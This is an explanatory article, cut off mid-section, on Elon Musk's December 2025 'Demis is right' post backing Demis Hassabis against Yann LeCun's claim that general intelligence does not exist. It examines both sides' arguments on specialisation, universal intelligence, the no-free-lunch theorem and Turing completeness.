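# Elon Musk's endorsement of Demis Hassabis against Yann LeCun on general intelligence

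## What did Elon Musk say, and when?

On 22 December 2025 Elon Musk posted "Demis is right" on X, the social network he owns, and added nothing further. He meant Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. Earlier that day Hassabis had used X to contradict Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, who had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

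The disputed phrase is part of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which several leading AI companies aim to build. Roughly, AGI means AI with the breadth of human ability. The Hans India's *Can AI Ever Match Humans?*, a news report on the exchange, describes it as a system that could learn, reason and adapt across a wide range of problems, much as people do. Hassabis's view implies that every human brain is a working example of general intelligence, while LeCun's implies that the human mind is not general, so the goal has the wrong name and may also need a different definition.

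When Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived, Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, observed that no one could agree on what that meant. Hassabis and Musk, who were on the same side of the December exchange, also define AGI differently. Hassabis has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which has LeCun as one of its four authors, quotes that definition and rejects it. Musk typically means technology smarter than the smartest human, according to Molla, in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*. A machine that matched people at nearly every cognitive task without surpassing the smartest of them would meet Hassabis's definition but not Musk's.

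### The three men in December 2025

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and now leads the development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on predicting protein structures. He had earlier estimated a roughly 50% chance that AGI would emerge within five years, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. His co-founder Shane Legg had said on DeepMind's podcast in mid-December that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

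LeCun holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. That month he was leaving Meta, where he had long been the most prominent AI scientist, and starting his own company, AMI Labs. AMI stands for Advanced Machine Intelligence, a phrase he had been using at Meta for some time in place of AGI. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in February 2025 where he took the same position as on the podcast, ten months before the exchange with Hassabis. He called AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialised.

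Musk ran Tesla and owned X and xAI, an AI company that competes with Google DeepMind. xAI was still a separate company at the time, but SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, later acquired it. In mid-March 2026, about a month after the acquisition, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* that Musk was rebuilding xAI from the ground up.

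### The kinds of AI at issue

A large language model (LLM) learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Most current AI assistants are built on one. "Foundation model" is a wider term for any large model that learns from broad data, which may include images and sound as well as text, and that people use for many purposes. Hassabis's post was about foundation models.

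A world model predicts how an environment will change if an agent takes a particular action. An agent with a good world model can simulate several plans and carry out only the best. In his Paris talk, LeCun described world models as "mental models of how the world works", which a machine should learn from sensory input such as video, and he expects the next advances to come from them. Since the beginning of the ChatGPT era, he has doubted that larger LLMs will lead to AGI, as Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) notes.

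Hassabis and LeCun disagreed in December about what the word "general" means and whether it applies to human beings, rather than about the promise of LLMs. Fortune (2026) reported that a month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, both said in separate remarks that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it.

### From the podcast to the endorsement

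LeCun made his remarks on The Information Bottleneck, a podcast hosted by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Allen Roush, in an episode released on 15 December 2025. (Shwartz-Ziv later wrote the 2026 paper with LeCun.) LeCun said the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense". He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and we only think of ourselves as general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the passage at length, and also quotes him calling people who expect AGI in a year or two "completely delusional".

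On 16 December, a one-minute clip from the episode spread on X. Six days later, Hassabis wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence, which Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2007, measures how well an agent achieves its goals across every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis used a less demanding standard, holding that a brain is general because it can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

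LeCun replied to Hassabis the same day that he objected mainly to the vocabulary, writing, "I object to the use of 'general' to designate 'human level'". He agreed that the brain is in theory Turing complete, meaning it could carry out any computation if it had unlimited memory, but said that under real constraints it is hopelessly inefficient at nearly all computations.

Musk posted about four and a half hours after Hassabis. It is less certain whether he posted before or after LeCun's reply. The Hans India describes Musk's post first and then calls LeCun's reply a "follow-up", while Benzinga presents the reply simply as an answer to Hassabis, and neither gives a time. The order would matter only if Musk was judging LeCun's defence as well as his original claim, and nothing in Musk's wording suggests that he was.

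### Why the date is December 2025 and not March 2026

Some accounts wrongly place the endorsement in March 2026, an understandable mistake because early coverage was vague about the date. Benzinga reported that Musk posted "on Monday", and Particle.news' short digest, *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'*, is undated.

The time of each post can be calculated from the long number at the end of its web address, which is 2003097405026193809 for Hassabis and 2003165966243598738 for Musk. The leading binary digits of these numbers represent the milliseconds between a fixed moment in November 2010 and the time of posting. Dividing by 2²² (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder removes the other digits, and adding the result to the starting moment gives the time. Hassabis posted at 13:36 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on Monday, 22 December 2025, and Musk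 posted at 18:09 UTC the same day.

Other evidence is consistent with the arithmetic. Goldfeder and colleagues cite both posts and date them to December 2025. The show notes for a year-end podcast episode, AI Explained's *What the Freakiness of 2025 in AI Tells Us About 2026*, link to Hassabis's post under the same identifier. Benzinga's report of Musk's post calls LeCun Meta's "outgoing" AI chief. By 7 January 2026 Semafor was calling Meta his former employer, so Benzinga is unlikely to have written its report as late as March.

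LeCun responded in a paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Shwartz-Ziv, posted on the preprint server arXiv on 27 February 2026 and dated 2 March. They propose a different goal for the field, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", and name Musk and Hassabis as objectors to LeCun's view. Press reports on the paper followed during March, and a reader who first learned of the dispute there could easily have thought Musk's statement was new.

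Musk did post about AGI that month, which may have added to the confusion. On 4 March he predicted that Tesla would be one of the companies to build AGI, and probably the first to do so with a humanoid robot. Finviz (2026) reported this prediction alongside optimistic remarks by Hassabis about the effects of AGI, so the two names appeared together in March coverage. Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026) reported that later in the month Musk replied to another user's video that three years sounded about right for AI to overtake human intelligence. Musk did not return to LeCun, or to the question of whether human intelligence is general, in either post.

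### What Musk left unsaid

Musk gave no reason for his verdict and defined no terms. Nor did he indicate which part of Hassabis's post he had in mind, and Hassabis had made several separate claims. Besides the charge that LeCun had mixed up two concepts, he had written that:

- brains are "extremely general";
- any finite system must nevertheless specialise to some degree;
- a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable;
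- the human brain and AI foundation models are both approximate Turing machines (a Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation);
- it is remarkable that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A biologist, for example, might think the brain is extremely general because of what people have learned to do, without relying on the argument about Turing machines. Hassabis and LeCun also agree on some of the claims, because LeCun conceded the theoretical point about computation and Hassabis conceded that finite systems specialise. Agreeing with Hassabis on either point therefore doesn't contradict LeCun's position. The remark about foundation models goes further, extending the argument from brains to the kind of system that Google and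 xAI both build. It is unclear from Musk's three words whether he meant to endorse that remark.

His wider views do not fill the gap. The Hans India notes that Musk has long maintained that superintelligent AI is inevitable, but someone could believe that about machines and still agree with LeCun that human beings are specialists. LeCun and his co-authors themselves aim for superhuman performance in their own programme. Musk usually uses "AGI" to mean a machine smarter than the smartest human. That definition does not help either, because such a machine might not be general in Hassabis's sense, and a brain can be general in that sense without being especially smart.

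Goldfeder and colleagues later credited Musk with Hassabis's whole argument. They write that "Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have claimed" that LeCun's side conflates general with universal intelligence, and that the two men "further argue" that the brain is general in the Turing machine sense. Hassabis did argue both points, but for Musk the paper cites only his post of 22 December, in which he agreed with Hassabis without repeating any of the argument.

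## Why does Yann LeCun say that general intelligence does not exist?

LeCun objects to the word "general". He holds that humans are specialists, so an AI as capable as a person would be a specialist too, and "general intelligence" misdescribes both. He does not doubt that machines will become as capable as people. He said both things in a single answer on The Information Bottleneck in December 2025, but much of the coverage reported only his denial that general intelligence exists.

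### The argument on the podcast

LeCun began by arguing that people say "general" when they mean "human-level", which is accurate only if human intelligence is general. He thinks it is not. People are good at finding their way around the physical world and at dealing with one another, because evolution favoured ancestors who could do both. They are bad at many other things, including some that other animals do well. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of echolocation.

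LeCun calls human generality "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder. Few people feel like specialists, since the same person can learn to cook, drive and do algebra. But LeCun argues that people measure their abilities against the problems they can think of, which are largely the ones a human mind can grasp, so they don't count their failure to solve problems they can't comprehend.

This explains why a specialised creature might feel general, but a creature that really was general would feel the same way, so it isn't evidence that people are specialised. To show that they are, LeCun needs examples of problems that people can recognise but still handle badly.

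When LeCun says there is "no such thing" as general intelligence, he means only that no mind is equally suited to every kind of problem. His claim doesn't rule out human-level intelligence, which people plainly have.

### Chess and Moravec's paradox

LeCun's main example on the podcast was chess, which he said people "suck" at because it requires looking ahead. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, each of which allows about 30 replies, so looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering about 810,000 positions. A computer can work through these quickly and keep track of the results, but a person lacks the speed and memory to do so. In a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, transcribed in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that whatever the cortex is holding fades within about 20 seconds to a minute unless another form of memory stores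 it.

LeCun made the same point more bluntly in *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with James Manyika for the journal *Dædalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). If people had general intelligence, he said, nobody could buy "a $30 gadget that beats you at chess". He also recalled that mathematicians could once make a career of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do far better.

But the gadget only plays chess. A generalist will usually lose to a specialist at the specialist's own task, so defeat at chess shows that people are not the best possible chess players, a weaker conclusion than LeCun wants. Goldfeder and colleagues try to strengthen the argument with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player in history. Carlsen has adapted to chess as far as any human has, and computers are still much stronger. They add that writing a program to beat him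 is no longer particularly hard. On this view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people.

The chess example strongly supports LeCun's claim if general intelligence means being able to reach a high standard at any task, measured independently of human ability. LeCun uses this test. The example is weak under the less demanding test of being able to learn the task at all, since Carlsen did learn chess.

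He also appealed to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. It has been hard to get machines to do things that people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, and much easier to get them to do things that people find hard, such as chess and calculus. LeCun said on the podcast that computers had mastered calculus decades ago but robots still could not do what any cat can. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be the world's best chess player within ten years. LeCun said it "took a bit longer than that".

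If walking felt easy because it was a simple problem, engineers should have solved it early. Goldfeder and colleagues explain the paradox by arguing that evolution made people very good at walking, but not at chess, because only walking mattered to survival. How easy a task feels therefore depends as much on people's own abilities as on the problem. This supports the idea that human ability is uneven, with peaks where survival required them. It doesn't establish how wide the range of human ability is, because a very broad mind could have peaks as well.

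LeCun also uses the paradox to explain why he expects little from training on text alone. He invoked it in a later interview with Fridman, in 2024, where he compared the data available to a child and to an LLM. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checks his figures. An LLM learns from about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, which would take a person on the order of 100,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in around 10^15 bytes through the eyes, if the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second. The summary also cites other estimates of the nerves' capacity that are about ten times lower. LeCun argues that most of what people and animals know about the physical world comes through the senses, and that this knowledge feels trivial only because everyone has it.

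### What LeCun does not deny

After dismissing general intelligence on the podcast, LeCun said that human-level intelligence is a reasonable thing to discuss. His answer to whether machines will match people in every domain where people are good was "absolutely", though he expected it to happen gradually. His most optimistic estimate for AI at the level of a human, or perhaps a dog, was five to ten years, but he said it could take 20 years or more if researchers run into obstacles they have not yet noticed.

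LeCun gives the same date for dog-level and human-level AI. According to the published description of the episode, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he regards reaching the level of a dog as the hardest problem in AI. A dog already understands how objects move and can plan around them, and he thinks getting from there to human intelligence is the smaller step.

LeCun's forecast is closer to Hassabis's than their argument suggests. Hassabis had put the chance of AGI within five years at roughly 50%, and five years is the short end of LeCun's optimistic range. LeCun used the word "delusional" only for people who expected AGI in a year or two. He was already thinking in decades in 2016. In slides for his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) guessed that the brain had about a million times the processing power of computers, a gap that 30 years of steady improvement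 in chips would close, and wrote "2045?" underneath.

Little of this reached readers in December. The Deep View's *Demis vs. LeCun* reported that LeCun had "shot down the idea that AGI is possible at all". That would be true of AGI as LeCun understands the term, but most readers would take it to mean that machines will never equal people, the opposite of what he said. The Decoder quoted his argument about specialisation at length but left out his forecast that machines will match people at everything. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025) introduced the subject as the idea that the industry should concentrate on "more modest and achievable tasks", which hardly fits that forecast.

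LeCun's claim that general intelligence does not exist is a point about language, and someone could accept it while expecting human-level machines next year. It is easy to misread as part of a prediction that AI will fall short, because he said in the same interview that AGI is not coming in the next year or two and that larger LLMs will never produce it.

LeCun's denial of general intelligence had puzzled readers before. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces slides from an earlier talk he gave at MIT. In them he wrote that there is no such thing as AGI, but also that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". One commenter pointed out that most people would call such machines AGI. Another thought that a reasonable position close to LeCun's would be "a purely terminological complaint",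 since plenty of sensible people think AGI was a badly chosen term.

### The reply to Hassabis

In his reply to Hassabis on 22 December, LeCun himself called the disagreement "largely one of vocabulary" and, as Webull also reported, described humans as extremely specialised.

LeCun conceded that the brain is in theory Turing complete, but he meant a properly trained brain with an endless supply of pens and paper. These replace the unlimited memory that no brain has. Someone who wrote down every intermediate result could in principle follow the instructions of any computer program by hand.

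LeCun objected that people would be very inefficient at many problems they could solve in theory. If a chess program examines a million positions a second, and a person following the same instructions needs a minute for each position, the person would need nearly two years without sleep to match one second of the program's work. That theoretical ability is worthless in a timed game. LeCun said that the same holds for the vast majority of computational problems, and that judging fairly how general a mind is means taking its efficiency into account.

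LeCun compared the brain to artificial neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. In theory, a network with only two layers can approximate any function as closely as one likes. In practice, it would need an impossibly large number of units for almost every interesting function, so engineers build networks with many layers. LeCun argues that the brain, like the two-layer network, should not be considered general merely because it could do everything in principle.

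In a limited sense, the dispute is about vocabulary. LeCun accepted Hassabis's central point about computation in theory, and Hassabis accepted LeCun's about specialisation in practice. They disagreed about whether "general" should describe what a mind could do with unlimited resources or what it does well with the resources it has.

### The counting argument

LeCun had mentioned on the podcast that there were mathematical arguments for his view, but he did not go into them. In his reply to Hassabis he also gave one, which compares the number of tasks that could exist with the number that a brain could perform.

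For example, three switches that can each be on or off have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. A task might require a yes-or-no answer for each pattern, such as whether at least two of the switches are on. A list of eight answers fully describes such a task. Each answer can be yes or no, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible lists, and therefore 256 possible tasks. Mathematicians call each task a Boolean function of three inputs. With n switches, there are 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) functions, so the number of functions grows extremely fast as n increases.

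| Binary inputs | Possible patterns | Possible functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024, or about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030 | 2^(2^1,000,000), or about 2^(10^301,030) |

The last row is LeCun's case. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. He simplifies the biology by treating each one as a switch that is either on or off. Recognising a cat by sight, for example, then means giving the right yes-or-no answer to each pattern of a million switches. There are about 2^(10^301,030) possible visual tasks of this kind. The exponent alone is a 1 followed by 301,030 zeros.

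To estimate how many functions a brain can represent, LeCun assumed that it has 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that 32 bits can describe each one. That makes 3.2 × 10^15 bits in total, so a brain can be set up in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways. Each set-up computes one function from the optic nerve's signals to a yes or no, and some set-ups compute the same one, so a brain can represent at most that many functions. Their share of all the possible functions is extremely close to zero, so LeCun concluded that people are ridiculously specialised.

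The arithmetic is correct, and the estimates that go into it hardly matter. LeCun's 2016 slides give the brain 10^11 neurons with about 10^4 synapses each, which makes 10^15 synapses, ten times the number in his reply to Hassabis. The possible functions outnumber the brain's possible set-ups once there are more than 51 switches if the brain has 10^14 synapses, or more than 54 if it has 10^15. An eight-by-eight grid of black and white squares has 64 squares, so on either estimate no brain could learn every possible way of sorting such grids into two groups.

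LeCun had used the same argument in the 2019 interview. According to the transcript in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he put the number of functions at "two to the one million", which is actually the number of input patterns. The error matters because if there were only 2^1,000,000 functions, the brain's 2^(3.2 × 10^15) possible set-ups would far outnumber them, and the argument would fail. His reply to Hassabis gives the correct figure.

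### Finite or specialised?

The calculation proves that no brain can represent more than a minute share of all possible functions, but the same is true of every physical object. A computer that stored one bit in every atom of the observable universe, about 10^80 of them, could not represent every function of more than 265 switches. A black and white grid of 17 by 17 squares, which has 289, would already be too large for it. If failing this test makes something specialised, then nothing that could exist is general, and the test does not distinguish a human being from a chess computer. The calculation establishes that people are finite, which Hassabis had never denied.

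It would also be odd to call it a failure of intelligence that a brain leaves out these functions, because nearly all of them have no pattern. A function with a pattern has a description shorter than the complete list of its answers. For example, the rule "at least two switches are on" saves listing every case. Short descriptions are scarce because there are far fewer short strings of symbols than long ones. Whatever language one uses, fewer than one function in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than its full list of answers. The rest have no rule to discover, so seeing some of the answers would give no clue to the others, and the only way to learn such a function would be to memorise all 2^1,000,000 entries.

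LeCun's response, which he gave Fridman in 2019, is that what looks random may only look random to us. His example was a gas in a closed container. A physicist can measure its temperature and pressure, which amount to a tiny number of bits compared with the position and momentum of every molecule. People call the rest heat, or entropy. LeCun thought it "very possible" that the molecules' movements contain strong structure that humans are not wired to perceive. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point more generally, arguing that people feel general because they cannot see their blind spots.

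There may well be structure that people cannot detect, but the counting argument is not evidence of it. LeCun compared his point with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the length of something's shortest description. By that measure, almost all the functions in his count are random, because short descriptions are scarce, and this would be true for any observer. Some of the remaining functions may have patterns that people cannot detect, but the count does not show how many.

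### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun gave a better argument in the 2019 interview, just before the counting one. He asked Fridman to imagine cutting the optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently shuffles the signals from its million fibres. No information is lost, because the shuffle is always the same. Yet LeCun was sure that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in an image usually belong to the same object. After the shuffle, signals from neighbouring points would reach distant neurons that are not connected to each other.

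Unlike the count, the argument about shuffled images distinguishes being specialised from being finite. A network in which every first-layer unit connects to every pixel would learn equally well from shuffled and unshuffled images, because it makes no assumption about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network, the type LeCun is best known for, assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, so it learns faster from ordinary images and does worse with shuffled ones. LeCun says the visual cortex resembles a convolutional network. That would make it specialised in the ordinary sense, with a built-in preference for one kind of problem over another of exactly the same size.

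LeCun reported no experiment, so his confidence about the outcome rests on what is known of the cortex's wiring. The specialisation is also very broad. Nearby points tend to be related in nearly everything in the physical world, and a mind adapted to that regularity can still learn to recognise faces, handwriting and galaxies. Fridman resisted on similar grounds. He was impressed that people can learn in so many domains, even if not in arbitrary ones, and he called the brain "impressively capable of adjusting to things". LeCun replied that it seems so only because we can't imagine tasks outside our comprehension.

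LeCun's strongest argument relies on examples rather than large numbers. He points to tasks that have a clear structure and that other systems do with few resources, but that people cannot do well however much they practise. These include playing chess as well as a computer, calculating logarithms quickly and, if LeCun is right about the cortex, seeing through a shuffled optic nerve. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar argument in their reply to Hassabis, saying that even if brains are approximately Turing complete, limits on memory, time and attention leave most problems out of reach. The examples show that evolution made people better at some tasks than others, but they do not settle whether human intelligence can still be called "general".

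### How long LeCun has held this view

LeCun's position predates his dispute with Hassabis and the launch of his company. His distrust of claims about AGI goes back at least to May 2014, when he warned readers in a Reddit question-and-answer session, quoted on the page *Yann LeCun*, not to be fooled by people claiming "to have a solution to Artificial General Intelligence". By 2019 he also objected to the term. He told Fridman that he did not like "AGI" because it implies that human intelligence is general, and when Fridman suggested dropping the word "general", LeCun proposed "human level" instead. In January 2024 he told *TIME* magazine that human intelligence "is not general at all".

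LeCun gave the same reason for preferring AMI in his Paris talk of February 2025. In LeCun and Manyika, he defines AMI as the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, "not necessarily human-level, because even nonhuman animals are really smart". It requires understanding the physical world and being able to plan, which he thought current systems came nowhere near. He uses a separate term, "human-level AI", for machines with all the capabilities of people, and he says this is what people really mean by AGI.

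AI companies already disagreed about the term AGI before Hassabis joined the debate. In August 2025 Language Log published a post on LeCun's preference for the term AMI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented on the post that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were very committed to AGI as a concept and had made it their target, while the teams at Anthropic and Meta did not believe the concept was meaningful.

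## What did Hassabis answer, and does his argument hold?

Hassabis gave two arguments that human intelligence is general. The first, from the theory of computation, is that a brain can in principle learn anything a computer can compute. The second, from history, is that people have achieved far more than their brains evolved to do. The historical argument is more convincing, although it shows only that human ability is very broad. The theoretical argument shows less than Hassabis claimed, because a system that can run any program is not necessarily able to learn every program.

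### Universal intelligence

Hassabis began by accusing LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, a concept Hassabis would know well from Legg, his DeepMind co-founder. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

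They imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. An agent's universal intelligence combines its rewards from every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

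- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is a single environment, such as the coin game.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
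- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as part of intelligence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

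IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which is a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter argued that it would score below a crude learner that only records which actions have led to rewards. They were unsure how people would score. Much of the human brain processes signals from the senses, so they called it "quite specialised" and wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might outscore people.

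Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness acknowledged that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter conceded that the ranking of two agents can change with the kind of computer that runs the programs, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

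### Did LeCun confuse the two?

LeCun might well be right that people are specialists by the standard of universal intelligence, but his counting argument sets an even more demanding standard. It gives every possible function equal weight, including the vast majority that have no pattern. Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence gives very complicated environments almost no weight, so an agent could fail at nearly all of them and still score highly.

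LeCun also counts efficiency as part of generality. Legg and Hutter wrote that they "simply do not care" whether an agent is efficient or relies on an absurdly large table of ready-made answers. Such a table could be extremely intelligent by their definition but a poor example of generality by LeCun's.

The charge that LeCun was confused is therefore inaccurate, but Hassabis had a point. LeCun was judging people against every task that could exist, and few people mean that by "general".

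Hassabis's standard for general intelligence is closer to universal intelligence than his post suggests, because both cover everything computable. Universal intelligence depends on how well an agent performs across that range, whereas general intelligence in Hassabis's sense requires only that a system could eventually learn any of it. His usual definition of AGI instead takes human ability as the standard, so humans are general by definition and no argument about computation is needed.

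### The no-free-lunch theorem

According to The Decoder, Hassabis was acknowledging the no-free-lunch theorem when he conceded that finite systems must specialise. Under this theorem, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

For example, suppose a learner must sort three objects, A, B and C, into two groups labelled 0 and 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to do it. The learner sees the correct labels for A and B and has to guess the label for C. One learner always guesses that C has the same label as B, and another always guesses the opposite.

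| A | B | C | Guess "same as B" | Guess "opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and a cleverer rule would do no better, because whatever labels A and B have, C is 0 in one of the two remaining cases and 1 in the other. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the general result, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over all ways of assigning two labels to the examples, every learner gets 50% of the unseen ones right.

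A learner can do better than guessing only by assuming that some answers are more likely than others, and it will do worse than guessing wherever that assumption is wrong. Hassabis accepted that every learner is specialised in this sense.

### Why the theorem matters less in a world with patterns

The theorem gives all eight rows of the table equal probability. This amounts to assuming that the labels are random, in which case nobody could learn anything from them.

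In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, cited the theorem in an essay to argue that general intelligence does not exist, a claim LeCun would also make eight years later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. A predictor that considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely will still give even odds on the next toss after a thousand heads in a row.

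Laplace's rule, an eighteenth-century formula, does better. After M heads and N tails, it gives a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) that the next toss lands heads. That is 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule works whichever way the coin is biased, and if the coin is fair, it soon settles close to even odds and loses very little. People are more general still. If heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, a person will notice the cycle, while Laplace's rule will just settle on a probability of about 1/3 for heads on every toss.

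Yudkowsky concluded that some learners are more general than others in any world with patterns, even though none is better than the rest in a world without patterns. Unlike octopuses, people can get to the Moon. They can function there, although none of their ancestors did, because the laws of physics are the same as on Earth.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether different real-world problems have enough in common for one learner to handle them. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images and gave them to convolutional networks. These networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which makes no sense for such a table, but they still learned rules that held for new examples. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, which they also found in GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, and even in untrained language models.

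This weakens the conclusion LeCun drew from the scrambled optic nerve. A system designed for one kind of problem may learn other kinds less efficiently but may still be able to learn them. LeCun could reply that people chose which data to collect, so the data may favour patterns that people notice.

### Turing machines and brains

Hassabis relied on the Turing machine for the theoretical part of his argument. The machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite set of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed list of rules specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter.

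To check whether a row of digits contains an odd number of 1s, for example, the machine starts at the left end in a state labelled "even". It switches between "even" and "odd" at every 1 and stops at the first blank square. On 1101 it finishes in "odd". For harder problems, the machine also writes symbols on the tape and reads them later.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of the other machine's rules. A system is Turing complete if it can do the same.

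LeCun had agreed in December that a brain with unlimited pens and paper is Turing complete. In a paper two months later, he, Goldfeder and their colleagues were more cautious about the brain, calling even approximate Turing completeness "far from an obvious fact". LeCun's original concession seems right if the brain has unlimited pens and paper. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk doing sums by hand, and anyone who can follow simple rules can carry out the machine's steps.

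Without paper to write on, a brain has a finite memory and is not Turing complete. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, even if they know the method. Hassabis allowed for this by calling brains "approximate" Turing machines. A laptop is also only approximately a Turing machine, because its memory is finite too.

### Running a program and learning one

Even a home computer from the 1980s would be Turing complete if it had unlimited memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. It could run a chess or translation program only after someone else had written one. Hassabis claimed more for general systems, writing that their architecture is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)".

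The claim is true if "learning" includes receiving complete instructions and following them, but the home computer can do that too. If learning means working out a rule from examples, the claim is false for any single learner that a computer could simulate.

For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence that it gets wrong at every digit by running the program and writing down the opposite of each prediction. This sequence is computable, because a program can generate it this way. Giving the predictor more time, memory or data will not help. If a brain is an approximate Turing machine, as Hassabis says, the same argument applies to it.

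Hassabis could answer this objection, because he wrote about the architecture and not about an individual learner. A second predictor with the same architecture but different settings might learn the sequence that defeats the first. The architecture could then cover everything computable, although no individual brain or model could. The sequence is also contrived, since producing it requires knowing all the learner's guesses in advance. The literal claim fails, but that may never matter in practice.

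Solomonoff induction can learn every computable sequence, but no computer can carry it out. It considers all the programs that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. MIRI describes it as "extremely general but utterly intractable".

Hassabis's condition that the learner have enough data is also generous. A table that stores every example can master any task with a finite number of possible situations, once it has seen them all. Chollet argued similarly in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a table that matches each new situation to the most similar old one could play any video game well if it had unlimited examples. Such a table can learn a great deal in Hassabis's sense without showing any sign of intelligence.

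### Are foundation models approximate Turing machines?

Hassabis also called AI foundation models approximate Turing machines. Some proofs bear on this claim, because researchers can describe a model mathematically in a way that they cannot yet describe a brain.

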